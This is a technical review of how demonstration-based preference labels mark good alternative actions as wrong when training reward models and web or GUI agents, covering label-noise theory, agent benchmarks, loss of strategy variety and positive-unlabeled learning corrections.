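In their 2016 paper, Menon and colleagues prove that uneven error rates preserve a ranking if errors are most frequent for borderline cases and become rarer as the true answer becomes clearer, and if the difference between the false-positive and false-negative rates meets a further condition. When all errors are false negatives, this further condition requires that the error rate never rise as actions become more clearly acceptable. They consider this kind of noise plausible when human annotators make the errors, and they test it on handwritten digits by mislabeling the most confusable ones most often.

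Bekker and Davis describe a similar condition for positive-unlabeled data, in which the chance that a positive example is labeled rises with its probability of being positive. Their examples are diseases, which are harder to diagnose when they have few symptoms, and advertisements, which people click on more when interested. The observed probabilities then keep the order of the true ones, including ties, since two equally clear positives have the same chance of being labeled.

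A doctor may miss a mild case because the patient looks healthy, but a demonstrator leaves out the "Cameras" menu because the search box comes to mind first, even if the menu is just as sure to work. Both actions have a true probability of 1 but very different chances of being labeled, so the condition fails for demonstrations. It might hold better where demonstrators avoid an action because they doubt it will work, such as clicking a button with a vague name.

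*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) describes a still weaker condition, the "invariance-of-order assumption" behind an earlier method. It holds that one example is at least as likely as another to be positive if and only if it is at least as likely to be labelled. For ranking, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is still a useful test of which comparisons are safe. In the original camera example, the comparison of A with B fails the test and the comparison of B with C passes.

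Menon and colleagues also show that the best classifier is the same for noisy and clean data if each example's label flips with a probability below one half, and that probability is the same whether the example is really positive or negative. This result offers agents little help, because false negatives affect only acceptable actions, and B's error rate of 78% is well above one half. Even when both conditions hold, noise can still change how actions are ranked. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the flip rate is half the true probability, which gives $\tilde\eta = \eta\,(3/2-\eta)$. An action with a true probability of 0.75 is then labeled acceptable with probability 0.56, while one with a true probability of 0.95 is labeled acceptable with probability 0.52.

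So only part of the ranking survives in the camera shop. If every action is either surely acceptable or surely not, and demonstrators never make mistakes and take every acceptable action at least occasionally, then with unlimited data every acceptable action scores above every unacceptable one, but the order among the acceptable actions reflects the demonstrators' habits.

### Pairs learn a ratio of habits

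Training on preference pairs gives the same pattern in a cleaner form. Write $d(a \mid s)$ for the share of demonstrators who choose action $a$ in state $s$, and $q(a \mid s)$ for the share of proposals. In 100 states with one proposal each, A beats B in $90 \times 0.4 = 36$ pairs and B beats A in $10 \times 0.4 = 4$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in scores that fits odds of nine to one is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. For any pair of actions,

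$$\frac{P(a \succ b \mid s)}{P(b \succ a \mid s)} = \frac{d(a \mid s)\,q(b \mid s)}{d(b \mid s)\,q(a \mid s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(s,a) = \ln\frac{d(a \mid s)}{q(a \mid s)} + \text{constant}.$$

The best-fitting score is thus the logarithm of how often demonstrators take an action relative to how often the policy proposes it. Whether the action works affects the score only through those two frequencies. C is never preferred in a pair, so its score falls without limit during training. Extra proposals multiply all the counts by the same number, so the gap of 2.2 between A and B doesn't change, although the single-action scores do.

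The choice of policy matters more. If the policy proposed A and B in the same proportion as the demonstrators chose them, with A at 72%, B at 8% and C at 20%, the two ratios would be equal and the good actions would score the same. A policy fine-tuned on the demonstrations, like one of those behind the WebPRM Collection, may come closer to this than an untrained one. A policy that proposed B more often than before would lower B's score further. Swapping the model that generates the negatives can therefore change the reward model's score for the "Cameras" menu.

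A filter that catches most false negatives may help less than expected. Suppose it removes 90% of the pairs that compare A with B, regardless of which one the demonstrator chose. The remaining pairs still favour A by nine to one, so the best-fitting gap is still 2.2. Having fewer such pairs does reduce their influence on a model that trains only briefly or must fit many other pairs with the same parameters. For single-action scores, the filter helps directly and raises B's score from 0.22 to 0.74.

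The example also shows how much a judge can gain from knowing the demonstrators' habits. When A and B come up together, a judge that always picks A agrees with the label 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an honest judge.

Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, built a preference dataset from hospital records of 18,585 patients with sepsis. Each decision was one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). They paired each treatment a clinician gave with a different one drawn at random, and marked the clinician's choice as preferred. Because every alternative was equally likely to be drawn, $q$ drops out of the formula. For a judge that sees the patient's full state, the best-fitting score is the logarithm of how often clinicians give each treatment to such patients, so a slightly different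 dose that works equally well but is given less often gets a lower score. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that the preferences are synthetic and assume that a human judge always sides with the clinician. The judge in their main experiments saw only six of the patient's 44 features, and it picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time.

### When the favourite is missing

Ranking A above B does not harm the user as long as the agent can take A. Problems arise when the agent has to choose between B and C, perhaps because the shop has no search box or the policy does not propose typing.

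With the original 90% and 10%, the model correctly ranks B above C. B scores 0.22, or 0.05 with more proposals, and C scores 0. An agent that picks the highest-scoring option would choose B and open the menu. An agent that acts only on scores above 0.5 would reject both and might give up on a task it could have finished.

If demonstrators choose A every time, B and C appear only as rejected actions, so a single-action scorer learns 0 for each, and no pair compares the two. The dataset would be the same if B were useless, so no training method can tell from the labels alone whether B is useful. Bekker and Davis describe the same ambiguity in general terms, noting that few labelled positives may mean that positives are rare or that they seldom get labels.

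If training stops early, the reward model can even score C above B. The policy proposes B twice as often as C, so B loses to A in twice as many pairs. If B and C start with equal scores and the model can adjust each separately, B's score falls faster and stays below C's throughout training. A policy that is better at finding workable alternatives makes this worse, because those alternatives get more negative labels.

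How much this matters depends on how often A is missing from the page. Suppose the agent samples four proposals from the same policy and takes the one the reward model scores highest, and the reward model always ranks A first. When A is missing, the policy proposes B two thirds of the time and C one third. The table gives the probability that the agent takes C.

| How the reward model ranks B and C | A is possible | A is missing from the page |
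|---|---|---|
| B above C | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| A tie, broken at random | 4.3% | 33% |
| C above B | 10.4% | 80% |

When A is possible, at least one of the four proposals is A 87% of the time, and in those cases the agent doesn't have to compare B with C. But if a task had ten steps like this one and C always ruined it, a tie between B and C would cause 36% of attempts to fail, compared with under 2% for the right ranking. When A is missing, the outcome depends almost entirely on how B and C are ranked. A test that always includes the demonstrated action among the options, as WebRewardBench and WebPRMBench do, can't detect this weakness.

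### What similar states can restore

The calculation so far assumes that the camera shop state appears many times in the data. But the WebPRM Collection has only one demonstration per task, so B counts as wrong wherever the demonstrator typed. The reward model can learn a score of 0.22 only if it pools what it learns from many similar pages.

Such pooling relies on what Bekker and Davis call the smoothness assumption, that similar examples have similar probabilities of being positive. Pooling can undo much of the effect of false negatives. If a demonstrator in some other shop opened the "Cameras" menu, the model may learn that category menus are a reasonable way to find a product, and so score B above C everywhere. The rarer the action, the more pages this takes. When demonstrators choose B 10% of the time, the chance of finding no example of it is 35% in ten similar pages, 12% in 20 and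 about 0.5% in 50.

Pooling does not remove a habit that demonstrators share across pages. As the number of similar pages grows, B's score settles at its average label, 0.22, instead of approaching 1. If nobody ever opens a category menu, more pages only add more rejected examples. Similarity can also lower a good action's score. B and C are both clicks on links, while A is typing, so a model that groups actions by type will pull the menu's score towards that of the irrelevant link. Typing into a second search box would score better because it closely resembles the demonstrated action.

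Additional demonstrations of the same states would help in a different way, by showing how uneven the choices are. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that accounting for selection bias improved classifiers even when they did not know exactly how the labelled examples had been selected, though this required further assumptions. If repeated demonstrations show that people choose B one time in ten, developers can give each of those examples more weight, but reweighting cannot help an action that has no examples.

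A reward model for web agents is usually a language model pretrained on a great deal of text about online shops, so even before training on the labels, it may well associate a menu called "Cameras" with a list of cameras. Label-noise theory describes the scores a model reaches with unlimited data and enough flexibility to fit it, so it probably overstates the damage from a short training run. It also implies that further training on these labels weakens that association.

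In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) measured how false negatives affect image classifiers. They trained classifiers on pictures that contain several kinds of object, but kept only one correct label per picture. The simplest method assumes that every other kind of object is absent. Most of these assumed negatives are right, because a picture contains only a few of the possible kinds, but the false negatives still noticeably reduced performance. They chose which label to keep at random, which satisfies the random-selection assumption. Under that condition, one of their methods for estimating the missing labels performed almost as well on the PASCAL VOC pictures as a classifier trained with all the labels.

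Arroyo, Perona and Cole (2023), in *Understanding Label Bias in Single Positive Multi-Label Learning*, then replaced the random choice of which label to keep with choices closer to those a person would make, using a larger set of pictures called COCO. They measured mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't. The simplest method scored 62.3 with random choice, 61.0 when the choice favoured objects near the centre, 59.8 when it followed data on which objects people spot, and 57.0 when it favoured larger objects.

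The method that did best when labels were chosen at random lost more, dropping from 70.7 to 61.2 when large objects were favoured, although it still beat the others. A repair that works well on randomly chosen labels may therefore lose much of its gain on demonstrations. The comparison is loose, because the measure ranks pictures for one kind of object, whereas an agent ranks actions within one state. It may also understate the problem for agents, because small objects still kept their label in some pictures, while an acceptable route that demonstrators never take has no positive label anywhere.

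## What happens to agents trained on the labels as they stand

Agents usually get better at their tasks when developers train them on uncorrected labels. Some of the gains are large, and they appear both on benchmarks that score finished tasks and on those that check single steps. But the studies reporting these gains seldom check whether the agent can still do a task in more than one way. Researchers who do count successful strategies have found that training sometimes reduces their number, though faulty labels are only one possible cause.

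An agent can improve and narrow at the same time. The quantity to watch is its off-demonstration valid mass, the probability it gives to acceptable actions other than the demonstrated one:

$$M(s) = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}(s),\; a \neq a^+} \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the acceptable set. Suppose that in the camera shop an untrained agent types into the search box 40% of the time, opens the "Cameras" menu 40% of the time and clicks on an irrelevant link 20% of the time. After training, the shares are 96%, 2% and 2%. The agent's chance of taking a good action has risen from 80% to 98%, while $M$ has fallen from 40% to 2%. On a page with no search box, if the other two actions keep their proportions, the agent now opens the menu only half the time, compared with two thirds before. A benchmark whose pages all have a search box would record only the improvement.

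### Gains from unchecked labels

Liu and colleagues make a good case that the harm is small. For each step of an expert's run, they sample one action from the untrained model and discard it if it is identical to the expert's. Otherwise, they show the model both actions in random order and reward it for picking the expert's. This Agentic Critical Training (ACT) is only the first stage. Ordinary imitation learning follows, sometimes with further reinforcement learning, and the finished agent never sees pairs of candidates.

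They tested it on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ScienceWorld (science experiments in text). The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, as success rates in percent, except for ScienceWorld, which is scored out of 100 points.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar tasks | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
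| Imitation | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Imitation for twice as long | 84.8 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 22.0 |
| ACT, then imitation | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the same pairs, then both | 93.6 | 90.1 | 41.4 | 33.6 |
| ACT, then both | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

On WebShop, ACT raised the score by 4.0 points, but doubling the imitation training (second row) raised it by 3.4. On ScienceWorld the extra imitation training barely changed the score, so nearly all of the 11-point gain came from ACT. The improvement on unseen ALFWorld tasks amounts to about five of the 134 test tasks, and the three runs behind the 83.6% figure had a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

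Liu and colleagues' assumption that sampled actions are worse on average is reasonable here. The expert actions came from people, specialised agents or official solutions, while the alternatives came from a general-purpose model with no training on these tasks. They add that most of the alternatives were recognisably worse, but give no count. On 400 held-out ALFWorld pairs, the model picked the expert's action 45% of the time before ACT and 86.5% afterwards. A judge that chose purely on merit and guessed on ties could score 86.5% even if 27% of the pairs were ties, so this accuracy is consistent with many false negatives.

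The reward includes partial credit of 0.1 for an action that differs from the expert's but is admissible, meaning that the environment would accept it. This does little to protect good alternatives. Because GRPO standardises rewards within each group, a group that contains only rewards of 1 and 0.1 produces the same advantages as one with 1 and 0. The credit has an effect only when at least one answer in the group earns 0. If four of eight answers pick the expert's action, three pick an acceptable alternative and one invents a command that does not exist, their advantages are +1.00, −0.94 and −1.16 respectively. Training therefore discourages the alternative almost as strongly as the invented command. A good alternative also gets no more credit than a useless but admissible command. On WebShop, Liu and colleagues switched the partial credit off because an agent can type any search query and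 no list can contain them all.

Mislabelled pairs may do limited damage in ACT because they only train the model to pick one written option over another, and the later training rewards other things. In one ALFWorld example, an agent trained only by imitation tried to put a cloth into a cabinet more than 30 times in a row. The agent with the full ACT training also repeated a failing action, but then detected that it was in the wrong place and walked to the table. One example is weak evidence, but we would expect the opposite if the labels had made the agent more rigid.

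Chen and Yuille use the labels more aggressively. They reject the agent's most likely action among those that differ from the expert's, yet their agent still improved. On the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters went from completing 21.7% of tasks to 41.4%. On Mind2Web, it went from 45.6% of steps correct to 64.4%. Rewriting the demonstrations in several formats raised the scores to 23.8% and 52.4% on its own, and the preference pairs added the remaining 17.6 and 12.0 percentage points.

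The τ-bench result is better evidence than the Mind2Web one because τ-bench requires the agent to finish the task. Mind2Web compares each action with a recording, so an agent gains points when it drops a good alternative and does what the demonstrator usually did.

Chen and Yuille also keep the preference term weak. They train on the sum of the DPO loss and an imitation loss, with $\beta = 0.008$ and a weight of 0.5 on imitation. By their analysis, the pull towards the expert's action at the start of training is proportional to $\beta/2 = 0.004$ from the DPO term and 0.5 from the imitation term. When they dropped the imitation term during preference training, a 2-billion-parameter model fell from 90.9% to 72.5% on StableToolBench, a test of tool use. So the results show that rejected actions work as a small addition to imitation, but give little evidence of what would happen if they provided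 most of the training signal.

Chen and Yuille draw new rejected actions from the current agent in each of up to five rounds. The 2B model began to decline after several rounds, while the 9B model reached its best score after one round and then levelled off. The 2B model's decline looks more like ordinary overfitting in a small model than damage from false negatives. If false negatives did more damage as training went on, the largest model should suffer most, because the AndroidControl audit suggested that a better agent's disagreements with the demonstrator are more often good actions. However, StableToolBench may not detect this damage, because it appears to compare single tool calls with a reference and so would count a good alternative as an error.

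The third success left the policy unchanged. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini propose five actions at each step and carried out the one their reward model, Web-Shepherd, scored highest. On WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on working copies of websites, the success rate rose from 23.6% to 34.6%, or from 39 tasks to 57. With the stronger GPT-4o proposing the actions, it rose from 31.5% to 39.4%.

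In this kind of search, a low score for a good action does no harm if another good action scores higher, and the mistake doesn't change the policy. In reinforcement learning, each such score would make the policy less likely to take that action again. Kim and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work because of its cost, so the success of the search doesn't show that the reward model would be safe to train against.

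The one small exception to the gains was on the GitLab tasks, where GPT-4o completed 18 of 32 on its own and 15 when the larger Web-Shepherd model chose its actions. GitLab often has several paths to the same function, and a judge that favoured one of them might do badly there. But a difference of three tasks is too small to establish that explanation, and GPT-4o-mini improved on the same site.

### Better steps, fewer finished tasks

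The most worrying result comes from Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of agents for phones and websites. One stage of their training uses a graded version of the matching reward, which gives an agent credit for choosing the same type of action as the demonstrator, typing similar words and clicking close to the same point. During this stage, the share of correct steps kept rising, but the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell on both mobile and web benchmarks.

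This would be hard to explain if the steps in the benchmark were a fair sample of those the agent meets. In a task of ten independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 92% should raise the chance of completing the task from 35% to 43%. If task success falls instead, either the agent is meeting situations that the step test leaves out, or some of the extra "correct" steps match the labels more closely without being better actions.

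Ant Group suggest that this happens because rewards for single steps do not teach an agent to put a whole run together. Elsewhere in the report, they also blame differences between the training data and real use. They do not discuss false negatives, but they observe that policies often become "overly deterministic" after this stage or after supervised fine-tuning. They therefore begin the next stage with a bonus for varied actions. In that stage, the agent practises on live devices and earns its reward for finishing the task.

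The scores after each stage contain another clue. These are success rates on AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on an emulated phone:

| Model size | Before the matching reward | After the matching reward | After practice on live devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 39.0% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| 8B | 57.0% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| 30B | 67.1% | 68.0% | 75.5% |

Training with the matching reward raised the two smaller models' scores by more than six points each. The largest model gained 0.9 points, or about one task, though it still had room to improve, since live practice then added another 7.5 points. A stronger model's departures from the demonstration may more often be good actions, in which case punishing them would help it little. The strongest model may also have had the least left to learn from recordings. The live stage changed the situations, the reward and the pressure for variety all at once,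 so we cannot tell from its success which of these had been the problem.

Kim and colleagues report an error that is easier to connect with the labels. In their case study of 30 successful and 30 failed runs, one of the most common reasons for bad scores was that Web-Shepherd misjudged what an action would lead to. For example, it gave a low score to a scroll that would have revealed the needed information at the next step. Web-Shepherd could well have learned this from its training data, because the filter counts a sampled scroll as wrong wherever the demonstrator clicked.

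Yet scrolls are underrepresented among the rejected actions, so a model that had learned only from the type of action would tend to score them too highly. Kim and colleagues attribute the error to poor reasoning about what comes next, which is just as plausible. To decide between the two explanations, one would have to find the pairs that label a useful scroll as wrong, remove them and retrain the model.

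The version of Web-Shepherd trained with a Bradley-Terry loss did worse than the main one, especially on WebArena's sites, which were not in the training data. A model that had learned the demonstrators' habits on familiar sites would show this pattern. Kim and colleagues instead attribute the weaker results to the Bradley-Terry version's poor use of the checklist of subgoals.

### Counting the strategies that survive

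Robert Kirk and others reported in 2023 that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, could make chat models' outputs less varied. For agents, the question is whether the lost variety includes distinct ways of succeeding at a task, which researchers have only recently begun to count.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, trained a small Qwen model in three environments: BabyAI, where an agent moves around rooms and handles objects; BabaIsAI, a puzzle game whose rules the player can change; and WebShop. They first fine-tuned the model on successful runs. Then they went back to states in the middle of those runs and had a much larger model propose different actions and play each one through to the end. They counted an alternative as a success if it led to success,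 regardless of what the original run had done.

The measure of variety is the number of distinct successful strategies divided by the total number of attempts. Successful attempts that differ only on the surface count as one strategy. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten attempts, using three strategies, scores 0.3. The table compares the fine-tuned model with the same model after DPO on the new data.

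| Environment | Success before DPO | Success after DPO | Variety before DPO | Variety after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| BabaIsAI | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| WebShop | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

Success rose slightly and variety fell everywhere. The labels came from results, not from a comparison with a demonstration, so the kind of false negative common in the WebPRM Collection cannot have caused the drop in variety. Some labels may still have been wrong, because the larger model could have chosen a good action and then made a mistake at a later step. Even so, preference training can evidently narrow what an agent does when the labels don't depend on demonstrators' habits.

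Ko and colleagues also sampled from the DPO-trained agent at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely actions more likely. Variety rose from 0.31 to 0.39, while success fell only from 0.68 to 0.67. Most of the strategies DPO had suppressed were therefore still in the model, though a user running the agent at its normal temperature would rarely see them.

Changing the loss also helped. Ko and colleagues kept the comparisons between successful and failed actions but added comparisons between pairs of successful ones, with a target for the odds between them instead of a winner and a loser. On the same data, this raised average success to 0.76 and variety to 0.40. To test whether variety was useful, they took successful runs in BabyAI, replaced one action in the middle with a different valid one, and let the agent continue. The agent trained with the new loss finished the task 75.2% of the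 time, compared with 69.7% for the agent trained with DPO. The new-loss agent was also better to begin with, so variety may explain only part of the difference.

Reinforcement learning can also leave an agent with a single route. In *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026) rewarded an agent in ALFWorld for completing tasks, training it with GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state. Asked to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the agent succeeded in all eight attempts and took the same route in seven of them. When Fu and colleagues added a bonus for visiting different places, it succeeded just as often and spread its attempts over three routes. They do not report how varied the model's routes were before reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that training narrowed them.

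Other researchers have found that reinforcement learning widens what agents can do. They measure this with Pass@K, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds. If training only made an agent repeat its most common solutions more often, the untrained model should catch up as $K$ grows, because its attempts are more varied. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026), the trained agents stayed ahead as $K$ grew, with three training algorithms and several base models. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) also reports that training widened what agents could do on tasks that require combining several uses of a tool, and contrasts this with earlier work on mathematics, where the untrained models caught up.

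These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always shrinks an agent's abilities, but they do not show that an agent keeps several ways of doing each task. *EliteReplay* (2026) introduces a measure of this variety, the number of distinct strategies among the correct attempts in a random set of $k$. Suppose an agent buys the camera in all eight of its attempts. Pass@8 is 1 whether it used the search box every time or used the "Cameras" menu in half of them, but the number of strategies is one in the first case and two in the second. *EliteReplay* also measures how many of the original model's strategies survive training, which is what one would want to know about an agent trained on demonstrations.

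Liu and colleagues, and Chen and Yuille, report large gains from demonstration-based labels, but neither group reports a count of this kind, so their results don't show whether variety fell. Ko and colleagues do report one, and it shows a loss of variety, but their labels come from executed actions.

### Four explanations for the same decline

Ant Group's falling task success has at least four possible causes, and more than one may be at work.

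Small mistakes carry an agent into situations that no demonstrator recorded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic result for an imitator that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps. The expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to $H\epsilon$, but once mistakes lead to unfamiliar states, the total loss can grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$ in the worst case. With a 2% error rate over 20 steps, $H\epsilon$ is 0.4 and $H^2\epsilon$ is 8. A test on recorded steps doesn't measure this added loss, because it puts the agent back on the expert's path at each step.

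Ant Group's explanation is that the agent fails to combine steps. An agent may choose well on each screen and still lose track of what it has done, or repeat a completed step. The matching reward scores only the current action, so it cannot discourage these errors.

Reinforcement learning also tends to sharpen a policy, even when every reward is right. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that, among correct solutions, those that were already likely are more likely to gain probability and also gain more of it. One reason is sampling. If an agent takes a good route 5% of the time and training draws eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that none of them takes that route. Training then rewards whichever other routes worked, and the rare one loses probability even though it never failed. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025),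 models trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems at first solved questions faster than the untrained model, but eventually solved fewer with the same number of samples.

False negatives also push the agent away from good actions directly. In the sharpening example, the rare route becomes less likely because it goes untried, but a matching reward makes it less likely even when the agent tries it and it works. This alone need not reduce the number of completed tasks, since an agent that swaps one good action for another still gets the camera. Task success falls only if the agent later needs the action it has given up, or if it also learns to avoid similar actions that have no good substitute.

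| Explanation | Could it happen with perfect labels? | What would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar states | Yes | The agent does well on the expert's path and fails soon after leaving it |
| Failure to combine steps | Yes | Each action is sensible on its own, but the agent repeats or forgets steps |
| Sharpening | Yes | Variety falls even when every label comes from a real outcome |
| False negatives | No | Variety recovers when only the mislabelled actions change |

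Ko and colleagues' experiment is the most informative about the third row, because they removed the comparison with a demonstration and the narrowing remained. It is therefore risky to blame false negatives for a loss of variety found elsewhere, though they could still make the narrowing worse. Ant Group's results fit all four rows. A breakdown of failures by whether the agent had left the recorded path would at least have tested the first row, but Ant Group didn't publish one.

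The fourth row requires two agents that differ only in the labels they were trained on. Ko and colleagues' environments would suit this well, because a researcher can return to any state and try each rejected action. One agent would train without the pairs whose rejected action turned out to work. The other would keep those pairs but train without an equal number of others, so that both had the same amount of data. If the first agent had more off-demonstration valid mass and recovered better when its usual route was blocked, the false negatives would explain the difference.

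### Why a closed list of actions can hide the damage

ALFWorld gives the agent a list of the commands it will accept, so two sensible agents will often choose the same one. Liu and colleagues' check for exact matches then removes the pair. A web agent can write the same good action in many more ways. "Sony camera", "Sony digital camera" and "cameras by Sony" may all bring up the right product, but only the one the demonstrator typed will pass an exact comparison.

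The ACT results fit this pattern loosely. WebShop is the only one of the three environments where Liu and colleagues had to do without a list of possible actions, and ACT added the least beyond extra imitation there. It gained 0.6 points, compared with 5.0 on familiar ALFWorld tasks, 4.5 on unseen ones and 10.8 on ScienceWorld. But WebShop also had only 3,071 training pairs, against 10,240 for each of the others, so the shortage of data could explain the smaller gain. In Ko and colleagues' study, DPO cut variety by 29% on WebShop and by about 12% in each of the other two environments. Their labels came from outcomes, which suggests that narrowing may hurt open-ended tasks more, whatever the source of the labels.

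A task can have many routes even when the agent has only a short list of commands. The number of routes varies enormously within τ²-bench, where agents work with a fixed set of tools. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) counts five distinct paths among 1,824 recorded runs in the telecom part and 1,521 distinct paths in the retail part. On GUI-Odyssey, a collection of phone tasks, 7,735 runs follow 3,601 paths. These counts overstate the number of good routes for any one task, because they pool different tasks and a path may be distinct only because it contains a mistake. They do show that the telecom tasks would be a poor place to look for lost alternatives, since those tasks have hardly any alternatives.

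Simulated environments also protect a narrow agent by staying the same. The cabinet is always open and the shop always has its search box. Real websites change their layout, run out of stock and hide menus on small screens, and a user may have reasons to rule out the usual route.

Fu and colleagues tested what happens when the usual route is no longer available, using ALFWorld tasks that they knew had more than one solution. The agent trained with GiGPO completed 99.2% of them under normal conditions. It completed 77.1% while obeying a user's instruction to keep away from certain places, and 77.9% when places it needed became unavailable. The agent trained with a bonus for variety completed slightly fewer under normal conditions (97.5%) but 85.4% in each of the harder tests. A developer who saw only the GiGPO agent's standard score would not have known that its success on more than a fifth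 of these tasks depended on a route staying open.

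## Positive-unlabeled learning and its tests in imitation learning

Developers can train on sampled alternatives without labeling them wrong. Positive-unlabeled learning treats the alternatives as a mix of good and bad actions and corrects the training loss for the share of good ones. In simulated robot tasks, this has produced better agents than treating all the alternatives as negative. But the correction assumes the demonstrations are a fair sample of the acceptable actions, so it does little for good actions that demonstrators seldom take, and by itself it cannot recover those they never take.

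### From the chance of a label to the chance of being acceptable

The basic argument comes from Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. As before, $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an action is acceptable. Suppose that only acceptable actions get the label "right", each with the same probability $c$, as the random-selection assumption requires. Then

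$$\Pr(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c\,\eta(x).$$

We can estimate the left-hand side by training a model to distinguish demonstrated actions from the pool. If we call the model's output $g(x)$, then $\eta(x) = g(x)/c$. With $c = 0.75$, a score of 0.6 means the action has an 80% chance of being acceptable.

Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the model's scores on demonstrated actions that it did not train on. An action that is certainly acceptable has $\eta(x) = 1$, so its ideal score is $c$. In an example with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labelled a fifth of the positives and estimated $c$ at 0.193 from only 20 held-out examples.

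The pool can also serve as training data. Given that an action has no label, the chance that it is acceptable is

$$w(x) = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

With the same numbers this gives 50% rather than 80%, because the missing label is evidence against the action. The developer adds the action to the training data twice, once as acceptable with weight $w$ and once as unacceptable with weight $1-w$. Elkan and Noto tested their methods on protein records, with a pool of 4,906 that included 348 unlabelled positives. Both methods did better than the best earlier one.

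### A loss that needs no negatives

Later researchers built the correction into the loss. Write $\kappa$ for the class prior, the share of acceptable actions in the pool. Let $\ell^+$ be the loss on an action when the right answer is "acceptable", and $\ell^-$ the loss when it is "unacceptable". With perfect labels, a developer would minimise

$$R = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell^-],$$

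where $P$ stands for acceptable actions and $N$ for unacceptable ones. The developer has no sample of $N$. But the pool $U$ is a mixture of the two, so

$$\mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-] + (1-\kappa)\,\mathbb{E}_N[\ell^-].$$

Solving for the last term and substituting it gives

$$R = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+] + \mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-].$$

Estimating all of this requires only the demonstrated actions and the pool. The middle term lowers the score of every action in the pool. The last term raises the scores of actions that resemble the demonstrated ones, by just enough on average to cancel the middle term's effect on the pool's acceptable actions.

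Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived a version of this for counting errors. They found that the hinge loss, a standard choice for classifiers, added a spurious penalty that grew with the prior. On handwritten digits with a pool that was 90% positive, the hinge-loss classifier misclassified about 9.9% of cases for every pair of digits, roughly the error rate from calling everything positive. A classifier trained with a symmetric loss, which avoids the penalty, misclassified between 1.4% and 8.9%. *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) then showed how to cancel the bias with convex losses, which are easier to minimise.

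A flexible model can still overfit when trained with this formula. The last two terms estimate the loss on unacceptable actions. That loss is never negative, but the estimate can be. Suppose the prior is 0.3, the average loss from calling the pool unacceptable is 0.5, and the average loss from calling demonstrated actions unacceptable is 2.0. The two terms then sum to $0.5 - 0.3 \times 2.0 = -0.1$. If the acceptable actions in the pool scored as highly as the demonstrated ones, they alone would contribute 0.6 to the pool's average loss. The average is only 0.5, so the model must score them lower, probably because it has begun to memorise the demonstrations. If the loss has no upper limit, the model can keep lowering the total by raising the demonstrated actions' scores.

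Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop this by putting a floor under the two terms:

$$\tilde R = \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^+] + \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_U[\ell^-] - \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell^-]\big).$$

When the difference falls too far below zero on a batch of data, their algorithm takes a step that pushes it back up. They tested this by training a neural network to separate even from odd digits, with 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled examples. The network trained with the floor did better on new digits than one trained on 100 positives and only 50 true negatives, which in turn did better than the network trained without the floor.

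### How large is the class prior?

Kiryo and colleagues assume that the developer knows the prior, which here is the share of proposed actions that are acceptable. For an agent, this share differs from page to page. A home page may offer many ways to begin, so 80% of proposals are acceptable, while on a payment page only 20% are. A developer who sets the prior to 0.5 for both pages will get scores that are wrong in opposite directions. Even if each acceptable action on a page is equally likely to be the demonstrated one, the best-fitting score for a good action is $0.5/0.8 = 0.63$ on the home page. On the payment page the formula gives $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$, so the score is capped at 1. The actions on each page are still ranked correctly, but an agent that rejects everything below 0.7 would reject every good action on the home page.

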